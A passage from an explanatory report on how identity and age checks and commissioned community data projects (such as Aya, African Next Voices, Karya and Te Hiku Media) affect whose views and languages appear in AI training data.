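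A developer could also give assisted text less weight. Suppose a group writes 10% of the text and uses AI for 60% of its texts, while everyone else uses it for 30%. Excluding all assisted text would cut the group's share to 6.0%, while counting assisted text at half weight would cut the share to 8.4%. Half weight would reduce the assisting model's influence without removing it. None of these experiments tested whether speech, labels or lower weights preserve people's opinions in a trained model.

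Developers who commission writing can also change the AI assistant that the writers use. Röttger and colleagues found that telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce how much it exaggerated that position. The exaggeration fell by 55% when the assistant generated several paragraphs and used the one that a trained model predicted would distort the position least. But writers then preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, partly because the chosen paragraphs seemed less clear and confident.

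In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people with AI help wrote more varied texts when they were paid for originality rather than technical quality. Those paid for originality used less of the AI's text, and much of the added variety seemed to come from their own edits. Their writing was still less varied than that of people working alone.

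## Natural experiments with identity and age checks

A human-only rule can check the author instead of the text. This avoids the mistakes of AI-text detectors, although a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's answer. Nobody seems to have measured how such a check would affect training data, but states and platforms have made people prove their identity or age before posting. These cases are natural experiments, in which researchers compare what people did before and after a change that the researchers did not control.

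### What a person might have to prove

| Proof | What the person usually provides | Who may be unable to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A passport or national identity card, often with a photo of their face | People with no documents, or with documents in a name they don't use |
| Being one unique person | A scan of the iris or face, or a document that nobody has used before | People with no documents and no scanner nearby |
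| Being above a certain age | A document, bank details, or a photo from which software estimates age | Everyone below the limit, and some young-looking adults without documents |

Proof that each account belongs to a different person would be enough for a developer who wants to keep out bots, without anyone's name. But services often use the same document to check identity, age and uniqueness, so someone who only has to show that she is over 16 may also reveal her name and nationality.

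### People without identification

About 800 million people, or one in ten people worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The number was about 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. Many are children whose births nobody registered. In the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021* (2024), about half of the people without proof of identity were children, and the vast majority lived in lower-income countries in Africa and South Asia.

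Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries now have identification. The share is below 70% in eight African countries, including Mozambique, Niger and Uganda, and the most common obstacles to getting it are the cost and the journey to an office.

Many of these people are also offline, so requiring ordinary identification might exclude few people who currently write online. Requiring a digital ID that works online is a bigger obstacle. ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* (2025) estimates that 2.9 billion people lack one, and that women, rural people and the less educated are the most likely to be left out of identification systems. About 2 billion people are offline, so if the two estimates are comparable, at least 900 million people without such an ID are online.

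### People who would refuse a check they could pass

An undocumented migrant may have a valid passport from her country of birth, but if she shows it before writing about her employer, she creates a record linking her name to an admission that she has no right to work. A dissident may expect the police to demand the list of verified users, and a whistleblower may expect the same of an employer's lawyers. More than 60 countries still criminalise sex between people of the same sex, and in other countries a gay man may fear being identified because he has not told his family.

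Even if these people trust a site not to expose them deliberately, it could lose their data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled disputes about age.

Whether someone will verify their identity to post depends on the subject as well as the person. A whistleblower might do it to share a recipe but not to report fraud at work. Her group's share of all text could then look normal while its share of text about workplace fraud fell to almost nothing. A developer who checked only overall shares would not notice, and the missing posts are the ones from which a model could learn the most about loyalty, secrecy and harm.

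### South Korea, 2007 to 2012

South Korea first required real-name checks on political websites in 2003, according to Poynter (2012). The rule expanded in 2007 to all sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and in 2008 to those with more than 100,000. According to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*, sites had to verify commenters using details such as their resident registration number, a national identity number. People could still post under a nickname, so this was mainly a test of what happens when a site knows who its users are.

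Researchers found that bulletin boards had fewer posts, comments and participants after July 2007, and that people deleted their posts more often. Insults and swearing became less common in comments but not in the posts that started discussions. Comments improved mainly because people stopped answering one insult with another. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons for the fall in activity, but the rise in deletions suggests that people had become more cautious.

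Poynter reports that the national regulator's own study found malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) is more favourable, calling the policy a partial success that kept public support.

Some users avoided the checks. Infopackets reported that abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites, which were exempt. In 2009 Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than verify its users, and people got around this by changing their country setting. The checks also created a target for hackers, who in 2011 stole the details of about 35 million users of the Korean sites Nate and Cyworld.

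South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the rule in August 2012. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), it also ended identity checks on people who posted support for or opposition to parties and candidates on news sites, because the checks violated users' rights to speak anonymously and control their personal information. However, the court upheld verification on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

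The Korean result is discouraging for value data. The checks seem to have reduced ordinary discussion a good deal and abuse only slightly. They would probably have worked better against bots, which have no registration numbers of their own, but nobody designed the rule for that purpose or tested it against them.

### Chinese microblogs

In December 2011 Beijing's city government ordered microblog companies to verify their users, and set a deadline of 16 March 2012 for existing accounts. Unverified users of Sina Weibo, the largest service, would be able to read posts but not write them. As in South Korea, people could keep a nickname on screen. In April 2012 Sina told investors that it had not managed to verify everyone.

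King-wa Fu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong examined posts from before and after the change and found signs that it had stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. This effect is hard to separate from that of censorship. Rumours of a coup spread that same March, and Sina and its rival Tencent then switched off comments for three days. The authorities said that registration would reduce rumours, but there is little independent evidence on whether it did.

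The rules became stricter in 2023, when the main platforms said they would display the real names of people who run very popular accounts on subjects such as politics and finance. Some account holders said they would leave or reduce their followers to stay below the limit.

The loss of dissident speech is probably larger in China than it was in South Korea, because the state that can identify writers may also punish them for their opinions. The loss is also harder to measure, because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write.

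### Facebook's real-name policy

In September 2014 Facebook suspended the accounts of several hundred drag performers and others, many of them in San Francisco, because they weren't using their real names. One person had reported them all. Some of the performers were known to nearly all their friends by a stage name. Other people used a different name to hide from a violent former partner or from relatives who did not know they were gay or transgender. Some moved to Ello, a small new network that didn't require real names, while others protested and negotiated with Facebook.

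Native American users had a different problem from the drag performers, whose chosen names did not match their documents. In early 2015 Facebook locked out Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer, because it doubted that her name was real. She was using her legal name and had documents to prove it, but the name looked wrong to someone unfamiliar with Lakota surnames. Issuing identity cards to more people would not solve either problem, because Lone Hill and the performers already had documents.

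Chris Cox, then Facebook's head of product, apologised to the performers in October 2014. He said the company received several hundred thousand reports of fake names every week, and that 99% of them concerned people doing harm, such as impersonators and bullies. If that was right, the policy helped remove many abusive accounts, but the other 1% would still be several thousand people a week. Cox's figure doesn't show that real names prevent abuse, since Facebook could have removed the same accounts for their behaviour.

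In December 2015 Facebook began asking people who reported a name to give a reason, and let users explain special circumstances, such as being transgender or a victim of stalking. This probably helped some people, but to explain their circumstances they had to tell the company what they might have wanted to hide.

Lone Hill sent in documents because she wanted her account back. People have no similar reason to verify their identity for a training corpus. A developer that ran a separate check might therefore lose many more people than these checks did, unless it paid them.

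### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. The maximum fine is 49.5 million Australian dollars (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Because the rule excludes under-16s, enforcing it well would widen the gap in young people's views that a date cutoff creates. The rule applies only to accounts, so a 15-year-old can still see many public posts but can't reply.

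Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. They had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. Meta has since put its own total at 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Many children had several accounts and some accounts were inactive, so these figures don't show how many people were affected.

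Surveys are a better guide to how many children lost access, and they show a much smaller effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with at least one account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% three months after it. An earlier survey of parents found a steeper fall, from 49.7% to 31.3%, but it included children as young as 8, and parents may have missed some accounts. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

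A June study in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of a group of young Australians were still using restricted platforms. ABC News gives their ages as 12 to 17, but *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives them as 12 to 15. The age range matters because 16- and 17-year-olds are allowed to have accounts. The 85% figure also refers to using platforms, which is not the same as having an account.

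Most of the children who kept accounts did not need workarounds. About half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test in which people opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. By October the government was reportedly preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

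In eSafety's survey, 37.1% of the children who still had accounts had listed their age as 16 or over. Their writing remains available, but under the wrong age. A developer who used declared ages to learn what 16-year-olds think would be using some writing by 13-year-olds.

Children also used messaging apps and online games more often, where web crawlers can't collect most of what they write. But the share of children using Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the rule covers Reddit. Reddit matters more than most platforms for training data, so the rule's early effect on that data may not have been what its designers or critics would expect.

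There is little sign so far that the checks turned away many people who were old enough. The regulator received some complaints about this but did not consider it a widespread problem. Software that estimates age from a face makes more mistakes near the age limit, so 16- and 17-year-olds would be the most likely to be wrongly turned away if platforms became stricter. At present, most of the mistakes seem to let younger children in.

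After three months, 65.4% of children said the rule had made no difference to them. Some reported better relationships or less pressure to be online, and others felt less connected. The number of complaints about cyberbullying and the abuse of intimate images had not changed noticeably in January and February.

In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law. Reddit's lawyer called it a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). A government lawyer described it as a modest and justified curb on political expression, The Straits Times reports. Two 15-year-olds had joined the other challenge, but their names were removed from the case over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if it failed.

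### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's age checks under the Online Safety Act, in force since July 2025, mainly aim to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material, but adults have to pass them too. The number of UK visitors to Pornhub fell by 31% in one month, according to The Independent. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* reports that daily use of VPN apps, which can make a person appear to be in another country, doubled to about 1.5 million people and then fell to 900,000 by November. Most of the increase was temporary, and nobody knows how much of it came from children.

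The 31% includes not only adults who gave up but also blocked children, people whose VPN made them look foreign, and probably others who switched to sites without checks. In a survey by Ofcom, the British regulator, only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check, although 25% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Some of the VPN users will have had other reasons for using one, and some may not have admitted to bypassing a check.

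Value data loses almost nothing when pornography sites lose visitors. But Reddit also checks the ages of British users who open forums marked as mature, which can include discussions of sexual assault or addiction. Someone who wants to write about being raped may not want to upload a photo of her face first. If she uses a VPN instead, a developer may attribute her post to another country.

Checks will become more common if Britain goes ahead with its planned ban for under-16s. Proving that someone is 16 is harder than proving they are an adult. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out that credit card checks don't work for 16- and 17-year-olds. Ofcom also rejects age inference, which guesses a user's age from behaviour, because it works only after a child has been using the service.

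*Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on a VPN website, summarises Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). It lists photo ID, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation as acceptable. It adds that 94% of UK residents aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, and that 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 have neither. The site may profit from people who want to avoid checks, so its figures need confirming. If the figures are right, the remaining 6% would depend on the other three methods, which often fall back on photo ID when they fail.

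### Credentials that hide the name

Supporters of identity checks can reply that a site no longer needs to see anyone's documents. With a privacy-preserving credential, a person proves one fact, such as being over 16 or being a unique human, and reveals nothing else. It works roughly like this:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office or a bank, by showing a document or having a body scan.
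2. The issuer puts a digitally signed statement on the person's phone, along with a secret number, k, that never leaves it.
3. When a site asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that shows it holds a valid signed statement without revealing the statement or the person's name.
4. If the site allows only one account per person, the phone also sends a code, c = H(k, site), where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

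A person always produces the same code on a given site, so the site can spot a second account. The code is different on each site, so sites can't use it to match their users. In a well-designed system, the issuer also doesn't learn which sites the person visits. The European Commission released a prototype app for proving age in 2025 and plans to use zero-knowledge proofs.

This credential would have prevented some of the harm in the earlier cases. A Korean site that held only codes would have had no registration numbers to lose, and Facebook could have confirmed that Lone Hill was a real person without judging her name. The credential does not hide the user's internet address or any personal details in the post. It also does not show who wrote the text, since a verified person can lend the phone to someone or post a chatbot's words.

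How well an ID system protects privacy depends as much on who runs it as on the mathematics behind it. In 2025 China introduced a national internet ID that lets people register on platforms without giving the platforms their names. The police ministry runs it, so it protects people's identities from companies but not from the state, which gives Chinese dissidents little reason to feel reassured.

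Credentials also leave the first step unchanged. Let e be the fraction of a group's text written by people who are able to enrol, and w the fraction of that text whose authors are willing to attach a check to it. The rule then keeps

k(g) = e × w.

Suppose that 60% of a refugee community's text comes from people who can enrol, and that they would verify themselves for half of it. The rule would then keep 30% of the community's text. With a credential they trusted completely, they would verify themselves for all of it, and the rule would keep 60%. Suppose also that 98% of everyone else's text comes from people who can enrol, and that they would verify themselves for 90% of it. The rule would keep 88% of that text without the trusted credential and 98% with it. A text from the refugee community would go from being about a third as likely to be kept as a text from anyone else to about three-fifths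 as likely. The credential would help the refugees a lot, but the 40% of their text written by people who can't enrol would still be missing.

Replacing the document with a body scan changes who is excluded. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives each person a credential. People without a passport can use it, but only if there is a scanner nearby. An injury or eye disease may also make a scan difficult. Users have to trust the company with their iris data, and they can't change their irises if it leaks. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that it had not obtained proper consent.

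A developer could exclude fewer people by accepting more than one kind of enrolment, for example by letting a refugee organisation or a village council vouch for people it knows. This would admit some people who have neither documents nor access to a scanner. It would also give those organisations power over who is verified as human, and a gay teenager or a critic of the council might be no more willing to ask them than to show a passport.

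## Field projects that pay underrepresented communities to write

Developers who commission new data don't have to guess who wrote it, and they can include people whom a date cutoff excludes. But the largest recent projects mostly collect speech and ratings, and rarely ask contributors what they think is right.

### Four kinds of commissioned data

People who write an original text choose what to say, so the text can contain their community's own views. Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere's research lab, is one of the largest multilingual projects to collect such texts. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), 2,997 volunteers from 119 countries produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. *Aya Model* (2024) adds that they wrote some pairs and revised others from existing datasets. An answer about how to turn down a wedding invitation would show something of the writer's norms,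 unlike one about photosynthesis.

Commissioned translations mostly carry the original author's views, as do machine-translated web pages. Aya's developers also released a collection of 513 million pairs, most of them made by reformatting or translating older datasets. The volunteers' pairs equal about 0.04% of that number. Much of the early work of Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, likewise involved translating or labelling news.

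Recordings of people reading aloud capture their accents but not their opinions. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) describes a Nigerian project that paid more than 250 people $15 each to read aloud about 250 sentences from existing datasets. Spontaneous speech is closer to original writing only if the prompt invites an opinion. For *WAXAL* (2026), 5,021 people described pictures in their own African languages. Someone describing a picture of a market uses her own words but may not say whether she thinks the prices are fair.

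Ratings record preferences directly, but raters can choose only among the answers in front of them, which a model has usually written.

### African Next Voices

African Next Voices pays people to speak. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on Meta's speech recognition system, reports that Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, with support from the Gates Foundation. They aim to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 of Africa's most widely spoken languages.

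*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) covers the Kenyan part, with recordings of people speaking Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. About three-quarters of the speech is spontaneous. Contributors picked a question or picture and talked about it for up to 90 seconds.

The organisers chose the subjects and reserved 40% of the data for agriculture and food. The other ten subjects included health care, financial transactions and customer service, but none was specifically about religion, family or politics. The team wrote the prompts in English or Swahili and then translated them, so the prompts were less likely to cover ideas specific to one of the five languages.

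The contributors were also better educated than most Kenyans. About 64% had been to college or university, and only 2.6% had no more than primary schooling. The recording app did not work reliably on older, cheaper phones. The organisers wanted at least 45% of contributors to be 40 or over, but only about 9% of those whose age they recorded were over 40. The organisers had set quotas and hired respected local people as recruiters, but these measures did not prevent the imbalances.

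In the South African part, described in *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) instead had teams of native speakers write at least 2,000 prompts directly in each of seven languages. They trained the teams to ask for reasons, for example "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" The teams still chose their subjects from a list in English. About 250 of the 3,000 hours are on culture and society. The organisers told contributors to avoid sharing personal content, which protects privacy but probably also removes some of the experiences that explain people's values.

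About two-thirds of the South African recordings are by people aged 18 to 29, and only 0.4% are by people aged 60 or over. The recordings could help fill the gap in young adults' data left by a date cutoff, but they would not improve models' poor match with older people's opinions.

*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes a project in Mali that recorded 512 Bambara speakers from the capital and areas fairly close to it. The team deliberately limited the range of accents because uniform recordings make training simpler. That is reasonable for a first speech recogniser, but recordings from such a narrow group are a poor way to learn what Malians think.

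### Karya in India

Karya, an Indian organisation that offers data work to people on low incomes, reaches people with less schooling. It describes its average worker as a woman in her early twenties who reached the last two years of school and has no formal job. By July 2026 it had enrolled more than 200,000 workers and paid them $4.42 million, or about $22 each. According to Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools*, the pay is about $5 an hour, so the average worker has worked four or five hours. NDTV reports that the most skilled tasks pay up to $25 an hour.

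Much of Karya's work is speech and transcription, but its Sanmati project is closer to data about values. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports that 20,000 low-income women in eight states helped identify gender bias in six Indian languages. The work produced more than 15,000 sentences, which Karya has used to build a test of gender bias in AI systems. In another project, Samiksha, Karya collected over 20,000 questions that people wanted to ask, on subjects such as health and law. Both projects mainly test models rather than train them, so they can show that a model is failing these women but don't improve it.

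Pay could influence what people say. A woman whose job is to look for gender bias may report more of it than she would otherwise notice, and a contributor who wants more work may avoid offending the person who checks it. In the Kenyan project, checkers attributed 99.9% of rejections to poor data quality, such as background noise, so there is little sign that they rejected unwelcome opinions, but contributors may still have censored themselves. A developer could test for this by asking paid contributors a few questions from an existing survey and comparing their answers with those of similar respondents.

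### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM (2024) and Meta's Community Alignment are collections of people's ratings of chatbot answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment and compares it with PRISM. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, 99% of them in English. Community Alignment has 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice. These explanations are original writing and could show whether two people preferred the same answer for different reasons.

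Before collecting these ratings, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found that ordinary chatbot answers are too similar for ratings to show what people want. For example, some users who write about struggling with a loss might want an answer that mentions faith, while others might not. If every answer on offer is secular, their choices don't show who wanted faith mentioned.

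The usual method draws each answer independently. With four answers per set, 15% of sets on average included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If the same rates applied there, that rater would see a traditional answer in about 10 comparisons with the usual method and about 40 with the new one.

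Even when the answers vary, a model writes all of them. This data might still pass a strict human-only rule because the rater is a person. Letting raters write the answers they want would reduce the problem but take longer.

The table compares the main projects, including Kōrero Māori, a campaign by the New Zealand Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. The figures for Kōrero Māori come from NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

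| Project | What people produced | Contributors | Amount | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Prompts and answers | 2,997 | 204,114 pairs | Volunteers |
| African Next Voices, Kenya | Mostly spontaneous speech | 4,677 | 3,005 hours | $16 per accepted hour |
| Sanmati, Karya | Judgements and sentences on gender bias | 20,000 | Over 15,000 sentences | About $5 an hour at Karya's usual rate |
| Kōrero Māori, Te Hiku Media | Phrases read aloud | Over 2,500 | Over 300 hours | Crowdsourcing campaign |
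| Community Alignment, Meta | Ratings of AI answers | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | $28 to $90 an hour |

### Effects on language ability

There is good evidence that data from a community can improve a model's performance in that community's language. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku Media improved its Māori speech recogniser. The word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training audio grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku Media also changed the model's design, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

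In Te Hiku's part of the country, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". One new version of the recogniser had a lower overall error rate but stopped handling this accent reliably and turned some words into nonsense. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed the two languages.

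They can't tell how much each addition contributed, but the case shows that a model can improve on average while getting worse for one group. Te Hiku's language specialists noticed this because they knew how the words should sound.

Crawled text can also improve a model's language ability. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected web pages in four minority languages of China: Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh in Arabic script and Mongolian in its traditional script. They chose the websites by hand because existing collections often mislabelled the language. They then trained a multilingual model further on this text and tested it on sorting documents into ten subjects. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 52% overall and from 44% to 73% in Mongolian, but barely changed in Uyghur, which the original model had already learned.

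This method doesn't require recruiting writers and yields far more text. The Kazakh part alone is 937 megabytes, or very roughly 60 million words. But most of the corpus is news, and the researchers warn that it may contain the outlets' biases. Since the Chinese state controls the news media, a Uyghur news article may be a poor guide to what Uyghurs think. Commissioned writing could capture their views, but only if contributors felt safe enough to be honest.

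### Effects on values

There is much less evidence about values. MC² tested two Kazakh models on 25 questions about everyday life and local facts, such as the currency. Each question had one answer that fits China and one that fits Kazakhstan. The model trained on text in the Arabic script, which Kazakhs in China use, chose the answer for China 21 times. The model trained on Cyrillic text from Kazakhstan chose the answer for Kazakhstan 14 times, little better than guessing. The questions tested knowledge of a place rather than its people's values.

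For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same kinds of answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated answers as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently. This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it does not prove that each model represented its group well.

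Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether models could learn particular values from different sets of answers. They used PRISM's prompts but had GPT-4o, rather than people, choose the preferred answers according to a given value, for example by always picking the more traditional one. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers hardly changed the models' values. When the answers were deliberately varied, GPT-4o judged that the fine-tuned model expressed the chosen value better than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time.

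The result shows that ratings need varied answers to have much effect. It doesn't show that ratings from real people, who disagree with each other, would have as large an effect. Nobody seems to have trained models with and without the African Next Voices or Karya data and compared their values. The experiment would be simple, although the farming questions might contain too few opinions to make a difference.

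### How far a million words goes

Suppose a developer pays 1,000 people, about as many as in a national opinion poll, to write 1,000 words each about what they think is right. They would produce a million words, which is typically about 1.3 million tokens in English and more in many other languages.

The new text would make up about one token in 11 million in a pretraining corpus of 14 trillion tokens. The developer would have to repeat it about a thousand times for it to reach even 0.01% of the corpus. A model would probably learn almost nothing distinctive from a single copy.

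The same text would make up a much larger share of fine-tuning data, a sixth of the total if the developer already had 5 million words of example answers. Text on this scale can matter, since Kutasov and colleagues greatly improved a model's conduct with three million tokens of example conversations. But their examples all taught similar behaviour, while a thousand people would contradict each other. A developer could handle this by labelling each text with the writer's background, so that the model learns the different views within a group instead of an average that nobody holds.

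If the same 1,000 people each gave 67 comparative ratings, they would produce 67,000, about two and a half times as many as PRISM contains.

A project could also collect a million words by recording speech, which suits people who rarely write in their first language. At 120 words a minute, that would take about 139 hours, or about eight minutes each from 1,000 people. The Kenyan project paid speakers $16 an hour, transcribers $38 and transcript checkers $27. If all three rates are per hour of audio, the million words would cost about $11,000, not counting recruitment and travel.

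Small commissioned collections are therefore most useful after pretraining. Developers could fine-tune a model on original writing and transcribed opinions, and use ratings of deliberately varied answers for preference training. They should also keep some of the data out of training to test whether the model represents people it has not learned from. For a language with very little text, adding this material to pretraining could help the model learn the language, but it is unlikely to outweigh the values expressed in trillions of words of other text.

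### Ownership and refusal

Contributors who agree to a recording may not want every company to use it. The Kenyan and South African speech collections have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. This helps African researchers who could not afford a paid dataset. It also means contributors cannot take the data back from people who already have it. The Kenyan team prohibits surveillance and discrimination, but the standard licence does not, so it is unclear how well anyone could enforce the team's ban.

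Community licences give the people who provide data more control over it. Te Hiku is a broadcaster owned by five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio service. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), limits use of the data to purposes that benefit Māori. In South Africa, a small speech collection called ViXSD uses the Esethu licence, which Marivate and colleagues say emphasises community ownership and ethical commercial use.

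Karya tries to give control to individuals. It says workers own their data and earn royalties whenever anyone uses it. Royalties are easier to arrange when a company buys a dataset than when a model has learned from millions of sentences, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence influenced an answer. It would be simpler to pay workers each time a developer trains a new model on their data.

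Some communities want to make decisions about their language data before anyone releases it. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, oversaw the creation of a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori (University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025)). An article reposted by Telkom University (2026) reports that Keegan has not released the voice publicly and is discussing with three iwi how they could become its guardians. A voice can identify a speaker's family as well as the speaker, so the speaker's consent alone may not be enough.

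Others would rather not give large companies their data at all. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands, because its value leaves the community when people give it to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Her objection concerns who decides how the knowledge is used, so higher pay would not answer it.

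If a community refuses, its views will be missing from the developer's data by the community's own choice. The developer should record this gap separately from those caused by filters or cutoffs, and should not fill it with machine-written imitations of the community's opinions. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Te Hiku is building a platform, Papa Reo, to help speakers of other small languages develop their own tools while keeping their data. Such tools could serve those speakers well, but the data behind them would not be used to train general-purpose chatbots.
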